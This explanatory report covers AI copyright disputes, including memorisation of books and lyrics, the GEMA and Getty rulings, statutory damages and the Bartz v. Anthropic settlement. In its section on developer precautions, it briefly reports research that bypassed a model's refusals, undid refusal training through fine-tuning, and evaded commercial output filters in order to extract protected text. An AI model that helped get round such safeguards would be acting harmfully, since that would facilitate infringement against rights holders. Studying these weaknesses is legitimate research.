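Repetition on the web doesn't fully explain how much of a book can be extracted from a model. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4 percent from a DeepSeek model and 6 percent from a Qwen model of similar size. The developers' choices probably account for much of this difference, although it is uncertain whether the DeepSeek and Qwen models were trained on the whole book.

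### The Munich and London rulings

Within a week of each other, two European courts considered whether a model can be a copy. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
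|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 11 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| Legal question | Do a model's memorisation of lyrics and its display of them infringe? | Is a model brought into Britain an "infringing copy" of photographs used to train it? |
| Premise about the model | Simple questions made it return the lyrics | It does not store or reproduce the works |
| Answer | Both infringe | It is not an infringing copy |

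OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the nine lyrics in the Munich case but denied that this made the model a copy. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. ChatGPT returned them in response to simple questions, such as what a song's refrain was. The court held that this was enough to show that the lyrics were fixed in the model, and that GEMA did not have to identify which weights stored them.

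Germany's text-and-data-mining exception allows people to copy works for computer analysis. The Munich court held that it covers neither the memorisation of song lyrics nor the chatbot's answers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. A developer that relies on such an exception for its training copies could therefore still end up with an infringing model.

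The London court never decided whether training infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*). Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could count as an "article" under that rule (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" was not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

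The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The courts applied different laws to different models, and the Munich court had outputs that matched the works, while the London judge, Smith, proceeded on the basis that nothing was stored. Both courts could be right on their own evidence, since Cooper and colleagues found that the same model can contain nearly all of one book and almost none of another. A British judge who had seen Llama write out *Harry Potter* might not have reached the same conclusion about Llama that Smith reached about the model in her case.

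Getty's appeal could make memorisation much less important in Britain. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. On that view, a model would be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty would then not need to extract any photographs from the model, and importing many models trained abroad on unlicensed works could be unlawful. The judge gave permission to appeal because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing at the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

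The Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, while OpenAI's appeal was still pending. According to *Klage der Gema*, by Rath (2026), the court found that Suno had violated composers' rights and must pay damages. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, reports that the case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. The court barred Suno from copying certain works or training on them without consent. That judgment was not final either, and the question of payment remained open. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case, C-250/25, gives the EU's highest court a chance to clarify the underlying rules for all member states.

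Even if the Munich approach prevails, it will help relatively few owners of works in a mixed corpus. GEMA won its case over nine song lyrics that anyone could retrieve from the model. The beekeeper whose article appeared once in a crawl probably can't show that any model stored it. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation claims are a poor fit for class actions because each owner would have to prove how much of their work a particular model had memorised.

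American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative work of its training texts. Cooper and colleagues think at least some models could be, if they have memorised enough of a book's protected expression. Fair use might still apply, especially if a company keeps the model on its own servers and the model generates only new text. A company that publishes the weights has a harder case for fair use, because it distributes the model itself. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they doubt that all open models deserve protection, since a developer may have made memorisation more likely by deliberately repeating particular books in its training data.

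### Who is responsible for the outputs

An output can infringe even if the model is lawful. This is a large part of the music publishers' case against Anthropic, which Judge Lee has yet to decide. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say that Claude, on request, produced the lyrics to their songs, distorted versions of them, and new lyrics that could replace them. The reproduced lyrics are plainly copies. Whether the distorted versions are copies depends on how much of the original wording remains. New lyrics that take nothing protected are not copies, so they can help the publishers only through their argument about market dilution. The publishers also say that Anthropic added its copyright safeguards only after they sued.

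Anthropic argues that users are responsible for these lyrics. This argument rests on "volitional conduct", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). In American law, the direct infringer is the person whose action causes the copy. If that person is the user, Anthropic could be liable only for its part in the user's infringement.

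Liability for contributing to users' infringement has become harder to prove. In December 2025, Judge Stein let the publisher Ziff Davis proceed with a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, quotes him as holding that "knowledge of specific infringements is not required". In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without conscious, culpable conduct, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). A plaintiff who relied only on OpenAI's general awareness of infringement would now probably struggle.

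The developer's case against direct liability is also weakest when an ordinary request can produce a copyrighted passage. Cooper and colleagues would place more responsibility on the user if it takes hundreds or thousands of prompts to extract the passage, and more on the developer if a simple question produces it. The London judge took a similar view of the Getty watermarks that appeared on some Stable Diffusion images. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that she held Stability responsible, not the user, because Stability controlled the training data. But that was a trade mark claim, and American courts need not follow her reasoning on copyright.

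### Missing copyright notices

Owners of openly licensed works complain instead that a model may reproduce their work without the name and licence that should go with it. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits removing such information in some circumstances. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the Act as requiring that the information be copied along with the work.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read the statute more narrowly in September 2026. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, code-writing tools trained on public projects. They gave examples of the tools reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But he held that the tools do not remove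 notices from existing copies, because they "create new works that never contained that information".

The ruling fits the statute's words "remove or alter", but oddly, it means that someone who deletes the author's name from a file may violate the statute, while a model that writes out the same code without the name does not. An owner can still sue over the output for ordinary copyright infringement, and the programmers' breach of contract claims remain in the case.

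The court did not decide whether a developer violates the statute by deleting notices before training, as some do when cleaning a corpus, because the programmers had forfeited that argument by not raising it properly. Sookman reports that Judge Stein allowed a claim of this kind to proceed in the Ziff Davis case, along with a claim about outputs distributed without their notices. Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind Judge Stein, who sits in New York, but they do bind Judge Lee. Anthropic cited this one to her the day after it came out.

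### What developers can do

Of the precautions, leaving a work out of the corpus has the clearest evidence behind it, from the tests on Phi 4. However, a developer has to know which works to leave out and may lose useful training data.

Cooper and colleagues treat deduplication as one of the choices that significantly affect how much a model memorises. They did not train matching models with and without it, so their results do not measure how much it helps. A deduplication program that compares whole documents can drop a second copy of a novel, but it will keep a thousand different pages that each quote the same paragraph. A developer that up-samples its best sources also puts some of the repetition back.

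Training a model to refuse requests for protected text helps prevent copying, but not reliably. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly the whole book after researchers bypassed its refusals. Fine-tuning can also undo this training. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted parts of *New York Times* articles.

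An output filter works separately from the model, for example by checking an answer against a list of protected texts and blocking long matches. Ahmed and colleagues were able to evade the filters on the commercial systems they tested. They were trying to, so their results don't show how often filters stop an ordinary user from receiving a protected passage by accident. A list of protected texts is also easier to compile for bestselling novels and hit songs than for the web pages that make up much of a mixed corpus.

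Refusals and filters reduce the number of infringing outputs but leave the memorised text in the weights, so they wouldn't address the Munich court's finding that memorisation is itself an infringement. They also offer little protection once a developer has published its weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

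## Calculating the damages

If any of this copying infringes, a court has to decide what the developer owes for it. The largest claims against AI developers are for statutory damages, which an eligible owner can take instead of proving a loss. The formula is a single multiplication:

total damages = number of eligible works × award per work

The award for each eligible work can range from $200 to $150,000, and the eligible works may be a small fraction of those the developer copied. Two competent lawyers can therefore calculate totals for the same corpus that differ by a factor of thousands.

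### The award for each work

Section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) normally sets the award at $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just". If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, meaning the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility, the court can award as much as $150,000, though the minimum stays at $750. If the infringer proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the court can award as little as $200.

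Either side can insist that a jury set the amount. In *Bartz*, the authors' suit against Anthropic, Judge Alsup expected a jury to decide Anthropic's state of mind and then weigh factors such as actual loss and the need for deterrence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Class Certification*, 2025).

Awards are usually low. Alsup's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) cites a study that found the most common award was the $750 minimum. But in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld $9,250 per song against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. In 2019 a jury awarded music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox for 10,017 works, nearly $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out that sum, and the Supreme Court later ruled for Cox.

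The statute largely rules out reducing damages to $200 for a developer that honestly mistook a protected book for a public-domain one. If the published copies the developer had access to carried a proper copyright notice, the court must give no weight to a claim of innocence. Nearly every commercially published book has a notice. Deleting it while cleaning the corpus doesn't help, because the developer had access to the notice before its program removed it. The developer may lose the argument even if somebody else deleted the notice first. Appeals courts have refused the reduction to people who downloaded songs without a notice, because the CDs sold in shops had one.

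Alsup gave the possible range in *Bartz* as $200 to $150,000, because Anthropic might have persuaded a jury that it reasonably believed its copying was fair use. Anthropic probably could not have qualified for the lower end for most of the books, because they carried copyright notices. Under the statute, nonprofit schools, libraries and archives owe no statutory damages at all for copies they reasonably believed were fair use.

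### Which works count

The number of works eligible for statutory damages is usually much smaller than the number of protected works in the corpus, mainly because of registration. *Statutory Damages*, a practice guide, explains that an owner who wants these damages must have registered the work in time. This generally means before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. An owner who registers after discovering the copying can still sue, but not for statutory damages or legal fees.

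The registration requirement excludes most of a web crawl from statutory damages. A hobbyist who posted an article about beekeeping in 2019 has a valid copyright but almost certainly never registered it. Rahman and Santacana (2023), in *Beyond Fair Use*, put the cost of registration at $35 to $800 and predicted that it would be a serious obstacle to class actions over training. Owners of foreign works can sue in the United States without registering, but they can't get statutory damages either.

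The statute also allows only one award per work in a lawsuit, however many times the defendant copied it. According to ARL (2008), an association of research libraries, the Copyright Act of 1909 had awarded damages for each copy or performance. In 1961 the Copyright Office proposed replacing this with a single award for the whole lawsuit, and after some copyright owners objected, Congress eventually settled on one award per work. According to the legislative notes on govinfo, a US government website, this limit applies whether the infringements were separate or part of a series.

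AI developers benefit considerably from the limit of one award per work, because they copy a text at nearly every stage of building a corpus. A company that downloads a novel twice, extracts its text, tokenises it and trains five models on it owes at most one award if the owner sues over all the copying at once. If two companies are jointly liable for the same copying, they share that award.

For this purpose, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". Copying an anthology of thirty stories might therefore lead to one award or thirty. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3*, a dispute from 2000 over a music-streaming service, the record companies wanted an award for each song, but the judge allowed one for each CD. Appeals courts have since limited the rule in ways that help copyright owners. Mondaq (2006) reports that the federal appeals court in New York allowed an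 award for each separately owned song when the infringer had compiled them. A developer therefore can't argue that its whole corpus is one compilation and that it owes only one award.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether each item has economic value of its own. In *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023), a property website had used 2,700 photographs that their owner had registered as a database. The court counted them as 2,700 works because the owner also licensed the photographs individually or by property.

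### Remedies for everyone else

An owner who registered too late can ask for actual damages, which are her losses plus any of the infringer's profits that came from the infringement. These are likely to be small for a single text in a corpus. Alsup noted that AI companies had bought books at a blanket price, at prices that varied by subject, or at the retail price, and that the price Anthropic later paid for a printed copy could be evidence of the author's loss. At $20 a copy, all the books in the *Bartz* settlement would cost less than $10 million, under 1 percent of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Owners could argue that they lost a training licence fee, not the sale of one copy, but they would have to show what such a licence was worth.

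Profits are even harder to calculate. There was evidence that Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when the company stopped training on pirated books, which suggests that the books as a group were valuable to the company. But each copyright owner has to connect the profits to her own book, and the effect of one book is almost certainly too small to measure.

A court can also order a developer to stop infringing and to destroy infringing copies. Since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on patents, judges have not granted such orders automatically. They ask whether money would be an adequate remedy, and they consider the hardship to each side and the public interest. Under this test, a judge could easily justify ordering a company to delete a folder of pirated books, but would find it much harder to justify ordering the destruction of a model used by millions of people. The copyright owner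 would probably first have to show that the model itself contains her work.

### How *Bartz* went from seven million files to 482,460 works

Alsup had ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use, so the next task was to count the books in it. The company had downloaded about five million files from the shadow library LibGen in 2021, at least two million from another, PiLiMi, in 2022, and 196,640 from Books3.

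Alsup allowed a class action only for the LibGen and PiLiMi files. These came with catalogues listing each book's title, author and publisher, and usually its ISBN, which identifies the edition. The Books3 files had only filenames, some as uninformative as "math", and 1,284 of the files were empty. The authors' lawyers had not shown a convincing way to identify the Books3 books, so Alsup left them out. Copyright owners could still sue individually, but in practice the poor labelling of these files reduced what Anthropic had to pay.

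To be in the class, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, the ASIN. Its owner also had to have registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The five-year limit is stricter than the rule for statutory damages. Alsup imposed it to spare the parties hundreds of thousands of small disputes, since courts presume that such registrations are valid. He also allowed only one recovery for a book that Anthropic had downloaded from both libraries.

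The final settlement list had 482,460 works, about 7 percent of the files from the two libraries. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) attributes the drop to duplicates, foreign editions, missing identifiers, and books whose owners registered the copyright late or never, but gives no count of the files removed for each reason.

Class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser say in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that they and their experts spent thousands of hours building the list by matching the pirates' catalogues with other records. The settlement price covered up to 500,000 works, with $3,000 more for each work above that. Anthropic could therefore have added some 17,000 books at no extra cost and freed itself from claims over them, but it did not. Counsel reasonably take this as a sign that the list is nearly complete.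 Owners of any qualifying books missing from the list keep their claims.

The table shows what Anthropic could have owed for this list at different awards.

| Basis | Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent minimum | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
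| Wilful maximum | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was four times the ordinary minimum but 2 percent of the wilful maximum. Mondaq's *Judge Certifies Authors Copyright Class Action Against Anthropic* reports that Anthropic put its exposure at up to $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion. Limiting the class to books that met the criteria reduced that maximum by about nine-tenths before anyone had discussed Anthropic's conduct.

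Some class members objected that $3,000 was too little. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, rejected the objection in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). She pointed out that the authors could have lost at trial, or won a sum so large that a higher court reduced it years later.

By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent. For 99.98 percent of the works on the list, the administrator had found contact details for someone connected with the work. This is good evidence that a developer can find the owners of registered books with identifying numbers. We can infer little from it about the rest of a mixed corpus, because the class criteria had excluded the books whose owners would be hardest to trace.

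The owners won't receive the full $3,100. The judge thought the lawyers' request for $187.5 million would be a windfall, and the eventual fee was about $101 million, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The lawyers also asked for about $21 million in past and future expenses. Subtracting the fee and these expenses leaves roughly $2,850 for each listed work, before interest and any money redistributed from unclaimed works. A novelist who takes the standard even split with a publisher would receive about $1,400.

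Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last of which may not arrive until September 2027. The first three make up 70 percent of the total, so the first payment to claimants will be about 70 percent of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that an earlier court-approved update to the site gave the expected date of that payment as 15 November 2026 or sooner. In October both sides told the court that they expected to send it in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). The parties must file an account of the money within three weeks of substantially completing the distribution. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed against the settlement.

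The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files and any copies made from them within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. One objector wanted the company to delete its models as well. Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement, so she did not decide whether a court could order it.

In the settlement, Anthropic stated that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. Press reports, however, often describe the settlement money as payment for training, and Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) says that Anthropic used pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic's statement can be consistent with the evidence of a "performance hit", because it covers neither unreleased models nor Books3. Class members gave up their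 claims over Anthropic's past downloading and training, but can still sue over anything its models write, or over any new copying since 25 August 2025. The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time and kept all their claims, which could be worth from $1.4 million to $270 million in statutory damages.

### Ten million articles and 499 songs

If all 10.8 million works that the news publishers assert against OpenAI and Microsoft qualified for statutory damages, the minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum for wilful infringement would be $1.62 trillion. Book authors' claims in the same litigation would add to that.

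The real number of eligible works is almost certainly lower. The defendants can challenge articles that the publishers registered late, listed twice, or printed but did not own, such as agency or freelance pieces. Such filters removed 93 percent of the files in *Bartz*, but that percentage may be a poor guide here because it started from a raw count of downloaded files, while the publishers chose the works they would sue over.

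The number also depends on what counts as a work. Rijo reports that the publishers want damages for each article, and according to PayAuthors, they argued in their October 2026 brief that the statute entitles them to this. The counterargument is that a newspaper is a compilation, so each issue qualifies for only one award. Newspapers often register whole issues, or a month of issues at a time. If the average issue held 100 articles, counting issues instead of articles would reduce 10.8 million works to 108,000, and damages would fall to between $81 million and $16.2 billion.

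Judge Stein has to follow the New York appeals court, which asks whether the owner issued the works separately or as a unit. In 2016 that court allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had sold both individually and on albums. A newspaper that gives every article its own web page is in a similar position, so the publishers seem to have the better argument for recent articles. Their case is weaker for old stories that appeared only in print.

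The count could shrink much further if Stein decides that training was fair use and only the chatbot's copying infringed. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. Even if each came from a different registered article, OpenAI would owe at most $3.6 million for them. But those logs are a small sample of ChatGPT conversations, and a reproduction doesn't have to be verbatim to infringe.

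PayAuthors gives the number of songs in the first suit by Concord and other music publishers against Anthropic as 499, so damages could range from $374,250 to $74.9 million. The alleged conduct is much the same as in the newspapers' suit, but the maximum claim is more than 20,000 times smaller.

Length does not enter the formula either. A 90,000-word novel earns one award, while the same number of words in 700-word news stories could earn about 130. If a developer paid for each word it had used, the novelist and the newspaper would receive the same amount.

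### Constitutional limits on the total

A court is very unlikely to make OpenAI pay $1.62 trillion. The jury could choose a lower award, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process also sets a limit. In 1919 the Supreme Court held that a penalty fixed by statute is unconstitutional if it is so severe as to be "wholly disproportioned to the offense". But courts have rarely struck down a copyright award on this ground, and the award of $9,250 per song survived such a challenge.

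That case concerned only 24 songs. The effect of multiplying a moderate award by hundreds of thousands of works is much less clear. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the total can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each violation is not, and told a trial judge to reconsider $925 million in damages for unwanted telemarketing calls. Martínez-Olguín mentioned this kind of risk when she approved the *Bartz* settlement, quoting an earlier ruling that a multibillion-dollar verdict could endanger a class's recovery.

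Due process matters most where the statutory minimum is enormous. A jury that thought $8.1 billion was too much for 10.8 million articles could not award less than $750 for each unless the defendants proved they were innocent infringers. Only the due process argument could bring the total below the statutory minimum. That argument may be weaker in the New York case than in a class action. Courts have worried that a class action can multiply small claims into a sum that Congress never imagined, but the newspapers are suing for themselves over works they chose to list.

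### What a sorting mistake costs

All these suits concern developers accused of copying protected text on purpose. Suppose instead that a developer tries to train only on public-domain books. It starts with a million books, of which 400,000 are protected, and runs a filter that catches 99 percent of the protected ones. The 4,000 it misses stay in the corpus. If all of them qualify for statutory damages, the total would be $3 million at the ordinary minimum and $600 million at the maximum for wilful infringement. At the *Bartz* rate of about $3,000 per book, it would be $12 million.

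The developer's state of mind matters more here than in the other examples. A company that ran a careful filter has a good argument that its infringement was not wilful, which would limit the award to $30,000 per book and the total to $120 million. An owner could reply that a company that knows its filter misses 1 percent also knows that it is copying protected books, even if it can't tell which. No court has yet decided whether that is reckless. The owner's argument would be stronger if the company had ignored a cheap way to find the remaining books.

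How many of the 4,000 qualify for statutory damages depends on why the filter missed them. The American books that are hardest to classify are those whose status depends on renewal. Owners could renew only registered copyrights, so nearly all the protected books in this group qualify. A foreign novel whose copyright Congress restored in 1996 may never have been registered in the United States, and its owner might be able to claim only actual damages. If three-quarters of the 4,000 were unregistered foreign books like this, the range of statutory damages would fall to between $750,000 and $150 million.

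The developer could pay people to check the books that the filter passed. At HathiTrust's pace of about five minutes per book, checking 600,000 books would take 50,000 hours and cost $2.5 million at $50 an hour. This is slightly less than the developer would owe at the minimum award, and far less than it would owe at the *Bartz* rate. But HathiTrust's reviewers could not determine the copyright status of three in ten American books. If the same were true here, a developer that kept only the books its reviewers cleared would discard about 180,000, nearly all of them free to use, to avoid copying at most 4,000 protected ones.

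## What large claims do to developers

A court may never order a developer to pay the largest of these sums, but the developer must decide what to do while a court still could. It can settle, buy licences, stop publishing details of its training data or, if it is small, close. Most predictions about these effects come from people who want a judge to rule their way, so those claims need checking against what has happened since.

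### How a class action leads to a settlement

If three authors sue over ten books, they can win at most $1.5 million in statutory damages, which most developers could afford to lose. A class action lets the same three authors sue on behalf of every copyright owner in their position, and the result binds all the owners who don't opt out. Judge Alsup certified the *Bartz* class in July 2025. The claim then covered every qualifying book in two pirate libraries, and the possible damages turned out to range from $362 million to $72.4 billion.

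White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025) explains that judges had rarely certified class actions in copyright cases, because the validity of the copyright, the similarity of the copy and the loss tend to differ from owner to owner. Anthropic's pirated library raised fewer of these problems because the company had copied whole files from the same few sites.

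A claim this large can make settlement sensible even for a developer with a good defence. Suppose the developer has a 90 percent chance of winning but would owe $30 billion if it lost. Its expected loss is $3 billion, so settling for $1.5 billion saves money on average. If losing would also bankrupt the developer, it has even more reason to settle.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class order before trial. A case normally continues in the meantime, so Anthropic also moved to pause it. In that motion, Anthropic (2025) said that the appeals court usually took about three months to decide whether to hear such a request, and the trial was only four months away. It called the class order a likely "death-knell", the courts' term for an order that forces a defendant to settle regardless of the merits, and described itself as the smallest of the many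 companies building language models with the same books. In its petition for review, it complained of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

The technology trade groups TechNet (2025) and NetChoice (2025) filed briefs in support, as did some groups that don't represent developers. Authors Alliance's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) lists two library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge as co-signers. Authors Alliance objected partly on behalf of absent authors, whose rights the case would decide without their participation, and quoted a law professor's warning of "business-ending liability".

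Some of the damages estimates in these arguments were much too high. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Bartz v. Anthropic* put potential damages at up to $1 trillion, which is roughly seven million books at $150,000 each. Law360 reported that Anthropic spoke of hundreds of billions. But Alsup's criteria for the class had already excluded most of the files behind those figures. The maximum for the remaining works was still far more than Anthropic could have paid in 2025.

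Alsup made the main opposing argument in his order. He called the suit "classic litigation" for a class action, because Anthropic had wronged every member in the same way, by downloading their books from pirate libraries (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). An author who might win a few thousand dollars also has little reason to file her own federal lawsuit. Refusing to certify the class would therefore have relieved the pressure on Anthropic largely because authors with valid claims would not have sued.

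Anthropic also predicted that disputes over who owned each book would make the class unmanageable. Owners later claimed 91 percent of the listed works, which suggests finding the owners was easier than the company feared. But because of the settlement, no court had to try contested ownership claims, so the prediction remains partly untested.

The parties agreed to settle in late August 2025, less than six weeks after the class order and before the appeals court had decided whether to hear the case. The timing fits Anthropic's account of the pressure. But Anthropic had already lost its fair-use defence for the pirated library, so *Bartz* doesn't show a developer abandoning a winning defence. Anthropic's remaining hope was that an appeals court would prefer Judge Chhabria's more favourable treatment of similar downloads.

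Other developers have continued to defend their cases in court. Meta went to judgment against thirteen authors and won. OpenAI has been fighting the *New York Times* in court since 2023, and the news publishers' claims could now exceed $8 billion even at the minimum award per work. Large claims don't make settlement inevitable, at least when a developer has plenty of money and no judge has yet rejected its main defence.

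### What the largest developers can afford

How heavy a burden the $1.5 billion settlement was for Anthropic depends on the date, because the company's finances have changed so quickly. In September 2025, the month it filed the settlement terms, Anthropic announced it had raised $13 billion from investors. In November 2026, it and some existing shareholders sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The revenue and cash figures below come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

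| Measure of Anthropic's finances | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Funding announced in September 2025 | $13 billion | 12% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 9% |
| Share offering, November 2026 | about $81 billion | 2% |
| Money on hand, October 2026 | $131 billion | 1% |

When it settled, Anthropic could not have paid the $72.4 billion maximum for the *Bartz* list and stayed in business, but by late 2026 it could have. So although the share offering shows that the settlement didn't hold the company back much, it isn't evidence that the earlier fear of ruin was invented.

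Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about risks, and Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, quotes the company as saying that the application of some copyright doctrines to training "has not been authoritatively resolved". Anthropic says the same of the terms of open-source licences, so it regards even some openly licensed material as a legal risk. According to the newsletter, the company believes in good faith that its conduct was fair use.

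The warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to pay. The risk section is nearly 100 pages long, and companies list even unlikely risks because investors can sue over an omission. Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Before the offering, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts said Anthropic faced "significantly less legal uncertainty" over copyright than OpenAI, according to City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*. If they were right, the settlement reduced Anthropic's legal uncertainty as well as ending the suit.

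The settlement did not end the lawsuits. In December 2025, a group of writers including the journalist John Carreyrou, who thought it too small, sued Anthropic and five other AI companies. Music publishers then filed a second suit against Anthropic, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* puts the claim at $3 billion, the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of 20,000 works. The publishers thought it might be the largest non-class-action copyright case in the country, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The judge has since dismissed the claims, though the publishers may amend and refile them.

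Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic on 29 August 2026 over what they say are tens of thousands of songs. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that the publishers want up to $150,000 per song, nearly fifty times the *Bartz* rate, and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information. *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell File $150,000-Per-Song Lawsuit Against Anthropic* (ArtistDirect, 2026) adds that they name Common Crawl as one source of the lyrics, alongside pirate sites. They are also suing two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, personally.

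Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) predicted that the deal could become a benchmark for other disputes. These plaintiffs are asking for far more, but the *Bartz* plaintiffs also asked for far more before they settled. It is also hard to show that the settlement caused the new suits. White & Case counted about 47 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025, two months before the settlement. The music publishers say that Anthropic's use of pirate sites compelled them to sue again. The company's downloading became widely known through the *Bartz* rulings, which the court would have issued without a settlement.

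### Small companies and open projects

Ross Intelligence closed its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of Thomson Reuters' suit. No court had ordered it to pay anything, and Judge Bibas did not issue his first major ruling in the case until 2023.

Ross had an interest in blaming Thomson Reuters for its closure, and other start-ups close without being sued. The courts also later rejected its fair-use defence, so the suit ended a product that Ross had built by infringing copyright. But a company with a winning defence would have faced similar legal bills for just as long. Lower statutory damages might have made investors less nervous about the case, but they would not have reduced Ross's legal bills.

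Open projects have withdrawn material after much smaller threats. In 2023 the site hosting Books3 took it down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, and Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, disabled access to its own version. In early 2025 the developer Edwin Rijgersberg withdrew GEITje, an open Dutch language model, after BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation, demanded it. He had trained the model partly on a collection that included pirated books. Neither withdrawal followed a damages award, and an individual who gives a model away has little reason to pay for a defence.

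There is less evidence about universities. The Norwegian Mímir project replaced some models after rightsholders objected to their release, but nobody had sued. There is no good count of the datasets that researchers decided not to build or publish because of legal risk.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't always end its use. Cooper and colleagues tested models on books from Books3 two years after its takedown. Groups that already had a copy could keep working with it, while newcomers found it harder to get one or share their results in full.

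### Insurance and promises to customers

A company can often insure against a ruinous lawsuit, but little cover seems to be available for claims this large. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would not cover the ordinary minimum statutory damages for the books in the *Bartz* settlement. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for future settlements.

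California law bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured caused by a wilful act. A finding of wilful infringement, which raises the maximum award to $150,000 per work, could therefore also leave a developer there without cover. Smaller companies may also have trouble with ordinary business policies, because Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. It is unclear how many insurers have adopted them.

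Developers have taken on some of their customers' risk. From 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend many business customers against copyright claims over their models' outputs, and to pay any resulting judgment or approved settlement. These promises, called indemnities, usually don't cover customers who tried to produce infringing text or switched off the safety filters.

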